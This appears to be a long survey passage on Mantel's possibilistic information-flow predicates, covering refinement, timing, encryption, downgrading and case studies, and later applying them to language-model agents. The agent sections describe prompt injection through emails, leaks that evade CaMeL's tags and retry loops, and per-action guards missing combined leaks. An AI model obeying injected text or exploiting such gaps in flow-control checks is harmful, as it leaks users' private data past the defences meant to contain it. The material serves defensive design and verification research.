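Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf proposed another approach in 1994, which requires everything the low-level user sees to be deterministic. Every refinement is then safe, but Mantel objects that the requirement excludes common forms of parallelism and many useful abstractions. His own solution seems better for early designs, where most choices are still open, but it requires an unwinding proof, which some secure systems do not have.

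In *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional*, Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann (2002) study refinement in a probabilistic setting. They find that a confidentiality-preserving refinement of one component does not always give a confidentiality-preserving refinement of the whole system, and they state a condition under which it does.

### For every run there is another run

Refinement can violate the kit's predicates because of their logical form. Noninterference for deterministic systems requires that any two runs with the same low-level inputs have the same low-level outputs. Two runs are enough to show a violation, and removing runs cannot cause one. The kit's predicates instead require that for every run there is another run with certain features. Removing a run can therefore violate a predicate, because it may have been the only one with the features required for some other run.

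This form also limits what testing can show. A tester who has seen ⟨h.l⟩ many times and never ⟨l⟩ cannot conclude that BSD fails, because ⟨l⟩ may be possible but rare. Any finite collection of runs is compatible with some system that satisfies the predicate, since one can always add the missing runs. Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties of this type hyperliveness, by analogy with liveness properties of single runs.

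Bauereiss and Hutter (2014), in *Possibilistic Information Flow Control for Workflow Management Systems*, point out that the predicates can be seen as hyperproperties, which connects them with a large body of later work. In temporal logics such as HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, a formula can describe several runs at once. Popescu, Bauereiss and Lammich (2021), in *Bounded-Deducibility Security*, note that these logics compare runs synchronously, that is, position by position. This suits the kit's predicates badly, because deleting h from ⟨h.l⟩ moves l from the second position to the first. The two runs then differ position by position, although the observer sees the same thing in both. One has to pad the shorter run with an idle step or use a logic that lets the runs advance at different speeds.

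Tools for such properties have improved. *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) is a model checker for HyperLTL on finite systems that handles any combination of "for every run" and "there is a run". Like the automata method for Mantel's predicates, it reduces the problem to inclusion between languages. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2024) extends the classical rules for proving programs correct so that they apply to sets of states rather than single states. It can both prove and disprove requirements of this form.

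### Runs that never end

Traces are finite, but many servers are meant to run forever. Suppose a system displays l forever unless the secret event h occurs at the start, in which case it picks a number, displays l that many times and then displays nothing more. Any finite number of l's is possible with or without h, so BSD holds, and so does BSIA with all events in ρ, even though only a run without h can contain infinitely many l's.

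Finite traces cannot express that a system must eventually do something, so the run that explains an observer's observation may stop where a working system would continue. This matters little if she wants proof that h has or hasn't happened, because no observer ever finishes watching an infinite run. It matters more if she knows that a working system never pauses for long, because a long silence then makes h very likely.

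Grewe and colleagues mention that Milushev and Clarke's *Coinductive Unwinding of Security-Relevant Hyperproperties* (2012) presents a variant of the kit for non-terminating systems. Coinduction is a method of proof for infinite objects. One shows that a match between two runs can always continue for another step, instead of reasoning backwards from the end of a run.

### Time

Events have no duration, so a system that answers more slowly after a secret event looks secure. A server whose longest traces are ⟨l⟩ and ⟨h.l⟩ satisfies BSD, even if the reply l takes twice as long after h.

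Adding a clock event t makes the delay visible. If the reply takes one tick without h and two ticks with it, the longest traces become ⟨t.l⟩ and ⟨h.t.t.l⟩. An observer who sees ⟨t.t.l⟩ now knows that h happened, and BSD fails as it should. Making the server always wait two ticks repairs the leak. The kit can therefore detect timing leaks without new predicates if the ticks are fine enough. If one tick stands for a second, a delay of a tenth of a second still goes undetected.

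Composition becomes harder, however, because components with a common clock share a visible event. Two components that satisfy generalized noninterference can safely exchange secret messages in both directions if they share no low-level events. If they share a tick, the composition theorems require an additional predicate for insertions directly before a tick. In practice, at least one component must be able to wait until after the tick to answer a secret message.

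The shortcut for untrusted programs has the same problem. It exempts a program from proof if the program takes part in no visible event, but a program that reads the clock takes part in every tick. Such a program could stop the clock from advancing, or let it advance only after a secret event.

A clock shared by three or more components does not fit the composition model. A shared event must be an output of one component and an input of the other, but two components that receive ticks from a third would share an input. Giving each component its own clock avoids this, but the clocks can then drift apart without limit in the model. For systems in which timing matters, definitions with a built-in shared clock, such as nondeducibility on strategies, seem the better choice, although checking them can take much more computation.

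### Encryption

The trace model also has the opposite fault of rejecting systems that are secure in practice. Encrypted output depends on the plaintext and the key, which are both secret. Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld observe in *Cryptographically-Masked Flows* that definitions based on noninterference therefore rule out programs that encrypt.

For example, a sender transmits one ciphertext every hour. If it has received secret message 1 or 2, it sends the corresponding ciphertext c₁ or c₂, and otherwise it encrypts a dummy message and sends c₀. Its longest traces are

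⟨m₁.c₁⟩, ⟨m₂.c₂⟩ and ⟨c₀⟩

where m₁ and m₂ are the confidential events of receiving a message. BSD fails, because c₁ is impossible without m₁. Yet an observer without the key cannot tell the ciphertexts apart, so she learns nothing.

Making the ciphertexts don't-care events would remove the failure, but the observer in the model would then no longer see that there is any traffic. To avoid this, Hutter and Schairer's 2004 paper, *Possibilistic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Encrypted Communication*, extends Mantel's kit with an equivalence relation on visible events, which relates events that an observer cannot distinguish. If c₀, c₁ and c₂ are equivalent, the run ⟨c₀⟩ is an acceptable explanation for what the observer saw during ⟨m₁.c₁⟩.

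This separates a message's content from the fact that it was sent. Suppose the sender has no dummy message, so that ⟨c₀⟩ is impossible. The observer still cannot tell message 1 from message 2, but she learns from any ciphertext that there was a message. Deleting m₁ from ⟨m₁.c₁⟩ leaves no run that looks the same, so the leak remains visible in the model. Hutter and Schairer also show how to reduce proofs for the extended model to the kit's existing unwinding techniques.

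An equivalence between single events suits encryption that uses fresh randomness each time. With a deterministic cipher, an observer can tell when the sender repeats a message because the ciphertexts are identical, and comparing events one at a time misses this. The equivalence also treats the cipher as unbreakable, whereas Backes and Pfitzmann's computational definition allows a small chance that it fails.

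### Deliberate release

Many systems are designed to release some of their secrets, as when a security officer declassifies a file or a program encrypts a document and publishes the result. The natural policy for such systems lets secrets reach the low level only through a trusted downgrader, so it is one of the intransitive policies that Mantel's composition results exclude.

Mantel proposed predicates for intransitive policies in separate work. In *Modelling Downgrading in Information Flow Security*, Bossi, Piazza and Rossi instead build downgrading into an unwinding condition. Whenever a high-level action leads from a state F to a state G, the system must also be able to get from F, by invisible steps only, to a state that looks like G to the low-level user. For this comparison, the low-level user sees only low-level actions, and no downgrading can occur.

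In one example system, a clerk makes a secret edit h, an officer releases it with d, and a public notice l follows. The system's longest trace is ⟨h.d.l⟩. If h is confidential and d is don't-care, BSD fails because l is impossible without h. Bossi and colleagues' condition holds because no notice can appear before the officer acts, whether or not the clerk has made the edit.

Now suppose that after this release the clerk can make another secret edit k, which produces a public notice m without the officer's approval. The condition must hold in every reachable state, including those after the first release. It fails here because m is impossible before k and possible afterwards. Without the requirement on every reachable state, a definition could stop protecting secrets after the first legitimate release.

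Bossi and colleagues prove composition results for their conditions, describe refinements that preserve those conditions and give a decision procedure. They work with processes in an algebraic language, so their results don't carry over directly to properties assembled from Mantel's predicates. An intransitive policy specifies only who may release information, so it doesn't limit how much of the file becomes public once the officer has acted.

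### Shopping agents and a hiring workflow

People have used the kit mainly for distributed systems at an early stage of design. One case study concerns comparison-shopping agents, programs that search several merchants for the best offer on a customer's behalf. Schaefer (2002), in *Secure Mobile Multiagent Systems In Virtual Marketplaces*, analysed the interests of customers and merchants and the threats to them, without formal proofs. Hutter, Mantel and colleagues (2007), in *Security of Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a general verification method from this scenario. They decompose the system's security requirements into requirements for individual agents and verify each agent separately.

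The agents communicate through a platform that forwards their messages but does not guarantee delivery. To protect a secret from one group of agents, the verifier proves BSD for each of the other agents, using a view that fits that agent's role in the communication. The method depends on some trust. For a similar decomposition, Schairer (2004) assumes that the platform is trustworthy and that someone controls or trusts a subset of the agents (*Towards Using Possibilistic Information Flow Control to Design Secure Multiagent Systems*).

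Bauereiss and Hutter adapted the method to workflows, in which users keep interacting with the system. In their example, a hiring process, human resources selects a candidate, two medical officers examine the candidate, and the process then either continues to a contract or returns to the shortlist. Human resources must not learn the contents of the medical reports. Each activity is a separate state-event system, and the activities exchange messages through the same kind of platform as the shopping agents use.

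They prove BSD and BSIA for two types of activity:

- A *user activity*, in which people read and write documents, satisfies both predicates.
- A *gateway*, which decides how the process continues, satisfies both if its decision does not depend on confidential data.

A composition theorem then gives BSD and BSIA for the whole workflow. The shopping agents needed only BSD, because the method did not allow don't-care events in the communication between them. In the workflow, sending a confidential document is a don't-care event for the sender, while receiving it is a confidential event for the receiver. Two components that both satisfied BSD leaked information when combined in this way, and requiring BSIA as well is enough to prevent the leak here. Bauereiss and Hutter checked their results in Isabelle with an early, unpublished version of the formalization that Grewe and colleagues later described.

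To prevent fraud, the process also has a separation of duty rule, under which no officer may carry out both examinations. This rule is an ordinary safety property. Enforcing it means removing the runs that violate it, which is a refinement and so could destroy security. Suppose there are only two officers, Ann and Bob, and their work on the first report is confidential. BSIA allows inserting an edit by Ann and then one by Bob. Neither of them may then do the second examination, so the process cannot continue. An observer who sees it continue therefore knows that they did not both edit the first report.

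Bauereiss and Hutter prove that enforcing the rule preserves BSD and BSIA in any one of three cases:

- The assignment of users to activities is not confidential, and users can take part only after their assignment.
- The users' events in the two activities are all visible or all confidential, apart from events that never occur.
- The system already obeys the rule.

The hiring process falls under the first case, since only the contents of the reports are secret and not the names of the officers.

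The weak point is the deliberate release of secret information. Human resources has to learn whether the candidate passed, so the officers write a short public statement based on the secret reports. The model assumes, without checking, that the statement reveals nothing more, although restricting it to "yes" or "no" would help. Bauereiss and Hutter say that the approach needs more work before it applies to realistic systems, including tools that translate workflow diagrams and methods for refining the abstract activities into code. Mantel and Sabelfeld connected the kit with a security condition for multithreaded programs.

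### Bounded-Deducibility Security

A view classifies an event as confidential or not regardless of where it occurs in a run. This is too coarse for a conference system in which some users are allowed to see the last version of a paper but not its earlier drafts. Whether an upload is the last one depends on what happens later, so no division of events into three classes can express the requirement.

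Popescu, Lammich and others developed Bounded-Deducibility (BD) Security for such cases. A policy has four parts:

- a function O that gives the sequence of observations in a run,
- a function S that gives the sequence of secrets in a run,
- a *bound* B, which relates two sequences of secrets if the observer must not be able to tell them apart, and
- a *trigger* T, which identifies the steps after which the policy no longer protects anything.

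A system satisfies the policy if the following holds for every run τ₁ and every sequence of secrets s:

*If T never occurs in τ₁ and B relates S(τ₁) to s, then there is a run τ₂ with O(τ₂) = O(τ₁) and S(τ₂) = s.*

For the drafts, B can relate any two sequences of uploads that end in the same version. The observer may then learn the last version but nothing else about the sequence. If B relates all sequences and T never occurs, the definition becomes Sutherland's nondeducibility.

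In *CoCon*, Popescu, Lammich and Hou used the framework to verify the core of a conference management system that two scientific conferences then used in 2015 and 2016. The table gives some of the properties they proved. In each row, a group of users can learn nothing about the secret beyond the bound, unless a member of the group has a role listed in the last column.

| Secret | Bound | Trigger |
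|---|---|---|
| Versions of a paper | last uploaded version | author of the paper |
| Versions of a paper | whether there has been no upload | author of the paper, or committee member once bidding has begun |
| Versions of a review | last version before the discussion, and all later ones | author of the review |
| Versions of a review | last version before the authors' notification | author of the review, or committee member without a conflict of interest once the discussion has begun |

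The two rows about papers show how the bound and the trigger depend on each other. A stricter bound allows less leakage, so more roles count as exceptions.

A trigger ends the protection permanently, which does not suit a social media platform where people can stop being friends. In *CoSMed*, Bauereiß, Pesenti Gritti and colleagues verified a research prototype of such a platform, also called CoSMed, by switching the trigger off and putting the changing permissions into the bound. A group of users can learn the versions of a post that were current while one of them had access, but nothing about the updates in between. The framework did not have to change.

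In both projects, Isabelle translates the verified core into Scala, and an ordinary web application, which the proofs do not cover, surrounds it. The cores are deterministic, so no programmer has to resolve open choices afterwards, which avoids the usual problem with refinement.

BD Security is possibilistic, so the system with the 99% accurate report would satisfy a policy that forbids any release of the bit. Its unwinding method cannot prove some secure systems secure. Its composition theorem requires that communication between components be observable, though its content need not be, and that at most one component produce secrets independently. Mantel's theorems have neither restriction. Like nondeducibility, BD Security also barely accounts for when a secret occurs relative to an observation.

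The kit has nothing comparable to a bound, which could close the gap in the hiring workflow. The bound would relate any two sets of medical reports that lead to the same verdict, so a proof would show that human resources learns only the verdict.

The difference also shows in the case studies. As of 2018, Grewe and colleagues had none comparable to the conference system or the social platform, and the hiring workflow models a process rather than a program that anyone runs. Popescu and colleagues developed their definitions while verifying particular systems and found the existing ones, including Mantel's, not expressive enough for their policies. BD Security therefore seems the better starting point for a web application with detailed rules about who may learn what. Mantel's kit is more useful when several components exchange secrets in both directions and the designer can say in advance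 which events are confidential.

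## Could the same decomposition specify the boundaries of AI components?

Nobody appears to have applied Mantel's predicates to an AI system. The nearest case is the comparison-shopping agents, whose programmers wrote out by hand everything the agents could do. The mapping below, for a mail assistant built on language models, is therefore a proposal. There are alternatives to it, since researchers have built several kinds of information-flow control for such assistants since 2025.

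A language-model agent is a program that lets a model choose actions, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message, and carries them out using functions called tools. The model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so a stranger who gets text into that stream can try to give the model instructions, an attack called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the newest message to some address, and the model might follow it. An incoming email is therefore not only private text that should not get out but also untrusted text that should not decide what the agent does.

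Some alignment researchers use the word "boundary" more broadly. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch defines an organism's boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between an inside and an outside. Once their values are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Cell membranes and national borders are rough examples. *agent membranes and causal distance* quotes a passage in which Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. A view in Mantel's kit is more limited. A designer chooses it for one observer, and it sorts events instead of regions of the world. But Critch's notion is statistical and allows for small leaks, and both features matter for language models.

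### Flow control for language-model agents

Most current designs build on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern of 2023, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that data instead. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass on without reading their contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the privileged model write a program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tags values with capabilities that restrict their use, and checks a policy before each tool call. CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two leaks. The first uses a program like this one:

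1. Set *rich* and *tmp* to true.
2. If the account balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send an email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as secret and the email goes out. The tags miss this leak because they track only what happens in one run, and the leak depends on what would have happened in another. The second leak comes from an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit, and an attacker can repeat the process to recover the whole secret.

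*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels every message with its confidentiality and integrity. Reading a secret or untrusted message raises the label of the whole conversation, and a policy then forbids certain calls. To avoid raising the label, FIDES hides such data in variables and can have a quarantined model answer a question about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The paper proves *explicit secrecy*, which means that changing the secrets does not change what the attacker sees along the path the agent actually takes. The choice of path may still reveal something. The paper rejects noninterference as too restrictive, since enforcing it would amount to forbidding most public actions after any secret read. The proof assumes a deterministic model and covers one agent with its tools, so it does not cover connected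 agents.

Both groups of researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with injected attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, and none did once Costa and colleagues enforced their policies. The price shows in the share of banking tasks that agents complete when nobody attacks them:

| System | Model | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
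| Basic agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | | 75.0% |

The last two rows come from Garby and colleagues. Randori is their own agent, written in LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value and every conversation carries a label. It resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Its lead over CaMeL comes partly from its policy, since Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's rules and may declare some untrusted data trustworthy.

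The theorem behind Randori is stronger than its benchmark result. Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in the LLMbda language, including programs that ask a model for code and then run it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model. Two agents combined into one LLMbda program need no separate composition theorem, because the theorem already covers the combined program. The guarantee would not cover anything outside the interpreter, such as CaMeL's retry loop.

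The work closest in method to Mantel's kit is PlanTERS, from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026). It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, she could also tell them apart by watching the reference agent on some input. One theorem covers every plan in which the monitor permanently withdraws all the tools an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proofs use unwinding and simulation in Isabelle, and a composition theorem separates the conditions on the agent from those on the monitor.

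That theorem does not extend to connecting agents to one another. Relative security is not compositional in general, as Dongol shows with a small example. An agent that can only read the inbox is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent with both tools can leak the secret by fetching an address that contains it.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, show a related failure in guards that check one action at a time. A scheduling assistant may reveal which slots are free but not why the others are busy. It offers slot 10 when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless alone, and when nine language models judged the actions one by one, eight never objected in 30 trials each. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight of the nine objected every time. BSD would also reject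 this assistant, because it never offers slot 11 without the interview.

Composition is thus a known gap. A central question in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) is how restrictions keep their meaning as an agent's workflow changes. *CONTINUITY* (2026) does give a composition theorem for agent controls, with seven conditions, including that every path to a protected effect passes a final check. But unlike Mantel's theorems, which concern what an observer can infer, it concerns who has authorized an action.

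### A mail reader, a planner and a sending tool

An example assistant has three components. The reader receives private emails and writes notes about them. The planner stores the notes, shows them to the user, and turns the user's requests into orders for the sending tool. The tool delivers each message to an outsider, who is the observer. Each name below stands for a family of events, one for each possible text.

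| | Visible | Don't-care | Confidential | To be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | | note | mail | accepts every email |
| Planner | ask, order | show | note | BSD and BSI |
| Sending tool | order, send | | | nothing |
| Whole assistant | ask, order, send | note, show | mail | follows from the rows above |

The outsider sees only *send*, but we have good reason to treat the other two events as visible too. If *order* were a don't-care event for the planner, it would have to be confidential for the tool. The tool would then fail BSD, because it cannot send anything without an order.

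*ask* is visible because otherwise BSD would hold for a planner that obeys every injection. Suppose *ask* were a don't-care event, and the planner obeyed an order hidden in a note. Deleting the note from ⟨note.order⟩ leaves an order that nobody requested, but one can repair the trace by inserting a user request for the same message. Making *ask* visible rules out this repair. Both choices are conservative, since BSD and BSI still hold if one later moves visible events into N.

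The reader component requires almost no proof. It has no visible events, so BSD holds automatically, and BSI also holds if a queue in front of the component accepts every email. The component may contain any language model, even one that follows every instruction in the emails. Mantel used the same argument for programs that may contain a Trojan horse.

Suppose the planner's model receives the user's requests but never the notes, which go into a separate store. An unwinding proof can then relate any two states in which the model has the same conversation history, even if the stored notes differ. A new note changes only the store, so the resulting state is related to the old one in both directions. Any order possible in one state is possible in the other, because the model has the same input in both. Showing a note to the user needs no matching step. The proof assumes nothing about the model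 except that the notes never reach it.

The side conditions are easy to check. Repairs may change the notes that the reader sends to the planner, and the planner sends nothing back. The planner must therefore accept every note and satisfy BSIA, and both follow from BSI. The tool shares only visible events with the planner, so no repair reaches the tool. The whole assistant therefore satisfies BSD and BSI. Whatever messages the outsider receives, the mailbox could have received any other sequence of emails. The same proof covers injection, because no email can make possible an order that was impossible without it.

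### Replies from the tool

Suppose the tool sends a delivery receipt back to the planner, and the outsider can see it too. The receipt is visible for both components, so there are still no repairs that cross between them. The planner may react to the receipt, for example by sending the message again, and its proof has to cover one more kind of event.

If the tool has an address book behind it, the planner sends the tool a hidden *query* and receives a hidden *reply*, and the two components also share the visible event *order*. This combination makes feedback dangerous, so the fourth case of the side conditions applies. The tool now handles both hidden and visible events and needs its own proof. An input queue satisfies the extra condition there, because the tool can then accept one more query directly before an order and answer it afterwards.

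The planner is harder to fit in because the predicates suit components that send messages and carry on, while an ordinary agent stops after each tool call until the result arrives. Deleting the reply from ⟨query.reply.order⟩ leaves such a planner stuck after its query, so BSD fails even if the tool always replies and the outsider learns nothing. The designer could treat the planner and tool as one component and prove that component secure by unwinding, or she could declare queries and replies visible and then prove that they never depend on secrets. Dongol's framework avoids the problem by excluding tools whose reply depends on the call, such as search engines.

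### A memory that two components share

Components in Mantel's model can share events but not variables, so a shared memory must be modelled as a component. Suppose the reader and the planner both write to the memory, and it passes each one's changes to the other as separate events, so that neither has to wait. If everything in the memory is hidden from the outsider and it accepts every write, the memory needs no security proof. Hidden messages travel in both directions between the planner and the memory, but this feedback is harmless because the two share no visible event. The planner must still prevent what it receives from the memory from affecting its orders.

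That restriction makes the memory nearly useless to the planner, which might need to store how the user signs her letters. So the designer divides the memory into a private area and a public one, and treats access to the public area as visible. The designer must then prove that private writes never change or block public entries. For BSD and BSI, it is enough to relate any two states with the same public contents. The fourth case also requires that the memory be able to take a private write directly before a public access, with no hidden message to the planner in between. Ordinary storage meets this requirement, but a memory that has to notify the planner of every private write before it does anything else does not.

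For shared storage, FIDES instead gives each variable in its datastore a label. A tool that writes to a variable gives it the combined label of everything the tool was allowed to read. The labels move with the data, whereas a view fixes the two areas in advance. Labels are more convenient when nobody knows beforehand which entries will be private, but they easily become more restrictive, an effect that *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls label creep.

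### What designers would gain

Agent policies often mix two decisions that Mantel's kit separates. A view specifies which events an observer can see and which are confidential, while the predicates specify what the observer must not be able to deduce about the confidential events. If the user's manager may read the emails and the outsider may not, the designer writes a view for each and uses the same predicates for both. The kit would also distinguish a system that reveals that a certain email has arrived from one that reveals that it has not, and few agent policies cover the second case.

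The larger gain is that the proofs still hold when a model is replaced. Companies replace their language models every few months, and benchmarks have to be rerun each time. In the mail assistant, replacing the reader requires no new proof, and neither does replacing the planning model if the new one still sees only the user's requests.

Looking for components that have no visible events or no confidential events also shows where proof effort is needed. In the basic assistant, only the planner needs a real proof, and the planner could be a few hundred lines of ordinary code around a model. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* supports a similar layout for a different reason. It models tasks and groups of agents as graphs and finds that confining sensitive tool calls to particular agents can reduce the number of tasks that flow control disrupts.

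Other mathematical tools might provide the same modularity. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa and Kohno (2026) use security games like those in cryptography to break the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness into modules, and prove that this decomposition is sound. Unlike a condition on traces, a game can express an attacker's chance of success.

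### When every output is possible

The most serious objection is that a language model can produce any finite text after any other, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. The model gives every possible next token some probability, usually tiny, and then samples from these tokens.

Suppose the planner's model does read the notes, and one note contains a ten-digit account number and an instruction to send it to the outsider. The model sends the account number nine times in ten and a random ten-digit number otherwise. Without the note, it could still send any ten-digit number. Every sequence of events is therefore possible, and all fourteen predicates hold, as they did for the 99% accurate report of a secret bit. Yet an outsider who receives a number can be about 90% sure that it is the right one, whereas a blind guess would be right once in ten billion times.

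Cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't help much, because the predicates then depend on which texts fall above the cutoff. A harmless shift in probability across the cutoff can violate BSD, while a large shift that stays above it goes undetected. A stricter definition on sets of runs forbids too much. Pandey and colleagues first define their property by requiring any two runs with the same permitted inputs to disclose the same thing, which, as they point out, also forbids randomness unrelated to secrets. For a sampling model, the requirement should be that the *distribution* of outputs does not depend on the secret.

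A second difficulty remains even without sampling. The kit starts from Tr, the set of possible traces. For a trained model, nobody can write that set down except by allowing every trace, and testing doesn't supply it either.

### Fixing the model's behaviour in advance

It seems right to apply the predicates to the software around the model rather than to the model itself. That software is ordinary code with a definite set of traces, and it decides which text reaches which model. This approach needs a safeguard, though, because if the specification describes the model only as able to output anything, a planner that shows its model the notes passes as easily as one that doesn't.

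The safeguard is to fix the model's behaviour before the run starts, as a function f from conversation histories to outputs, and to require BSD and BSI for every f separately. The planner that hides the notes passes for every f, but the planner that reveals them fails because some f outputs the account number when the note is present and outputs nothing when it is absent. Since the proof covers every possible f, it requires no knowledge of the trained model.

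Existing work on agents uses this device. In Dongol's framework, the attacker chooses how the model reacts to untrusted text, and the semantics is deterministic after that choice. Garby and colleagues write their interpreter as a deterministic function of an oracle that supplies the model's responses, and they prove that drawing the oracle at random gives exactly the same probabilities as the sampling model.

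The same step removes the concern about probabilities for the mail assistant. If, for each fixed f, the outsider receives the same messages whatever the mail contains, then drawing f at random gives her the same distribution of messages whatever the mail contains. This requires that the random draw does not depend on the mail, that the two models draw their randomness independently, and that the timing and order of events reveal nothing about the mail.

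So a component in which a model reads confidential events and chooses visible ones should count as leaking, even if its trace set satisfies every predicate. For the other components, the predicates are useful for testing how they are connected. Satisfying them gives much the same guarantee that the dual-LLM pattern aims at, and LLMbda already offers that guarantee in executable form for a single agent. Mantel's theorems would add most where several separately built components exchange hidden messages, a case that PlanTERS and the FIDES theorem do not cover.

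### Agents that have to release something

Many useful tasks need a model that reads secrets and acts on them. If the user wants the assistant to answer meeting requests with a free slot, the orders must depend on the mail and the calendar. BSD then fails for the planner, as it should, and the kit offers no way to allow disclosure of only the free slot.

Agent designers have found several partial solutions. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no, which carries at most one bit. A choice among n fixed labels carries at most log₂ n bits. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent start a temporary branch that reads untrusted data and returns its result only in a restricted format. These limits apply to each answer separately, so a thousand yes-or-no answers can still leak a thousand bits.

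Relative security needs no list of permitted releases, because the uninjected task serves as the policy. If the assistant would send a calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar does not count as a leak. But this policy can permit too much. In Dongol's example, a task reads one guess from the attacker and replies whether it equals the secret. For any two secrets, the attacker can choose a guess that distinguishes them, so an injection that sends the entire secret counts as secure, although a normal run reveals only one bit. Dongol's stricter, uniform version rejects this case.

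A bound from Bounded-Deducibility Security would suit the mail assistant better, since it could limit the release to the free slot, as with the verdict in the hiring workflow. But someone would have to write a separate bound for each task, which relative security was designed to avoid.

### What a probabilistic version would need

For components that must mix secrets with visible output, one would have to rebuild the predicates with probabilities. Let P(w | β) be the probability that the observer sees exactly the sequence w after the run β, if no further confidential event occurs. The counterpart of BSD and BSI for a confidential event c would be

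P(w | β.c) = P(w | β)

for every w. The two dimensions of secrecy then largely merge. A set of possible observations can grow without losing any members, so deletion and insertion are separate conditions in the original kit. Probabilities add up to one, so if c makes some observation more likely, it must make another less likely.

The exception is a system that may hang, because the probabilities of its finished runs can add up to less than one. For this case, Garby and colleagues require only that the two distributions be *compatible*, meaning that a third distribution, with total at most one, is at least as large as both everywhere. Suppose a program outputs a or b with probability ½ each for one secret, and for another secret outputs a with probability ½ and otherwise hangs. These distributions are compatible because the first is at least as large as the second everywhere, so it can also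 serve as the third. A program that outputs a with probability 0.6 for one secret and b with probability 0.6 for the other does not meet the requirement, because the third distribution would need a total of at least 1.2. If two distributions are compatible, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of their probabilities of hanging.

Composition would take more work. Users and attackers choose their inputs, so the guarantee must hold for every strategy they might follow. The definition also needs a way to choose which component moves next without depending on secrets. Most importantly, instead of exhibiting one other run, a repair would have to replace a set of runs with others of the same total probability, and preserve that total when it changed a message to another component. Mantel's zipping lemma guarantees only that some joint run exists, so composition would require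 a new lemma.

Exact equality is also too strict a requirement for a trained model that reads secrets. One could allow the two distributions to differ by a small statistical distance ε per message, in the spirit of Critch's approximate boundaries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests a related approach, in which labels record how much information an output carries about each source. But the distances per message add up, so after n messages the guarantee is only that the distributions differ by at most nε.

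A small ε is also hard to measure. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can establish with certainty whether an arbitrary model's output is independent of a secret. They found no leak in 80 episodes of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Even if one could read that figure as an ε, it would guarantee nothing after 28 messages.
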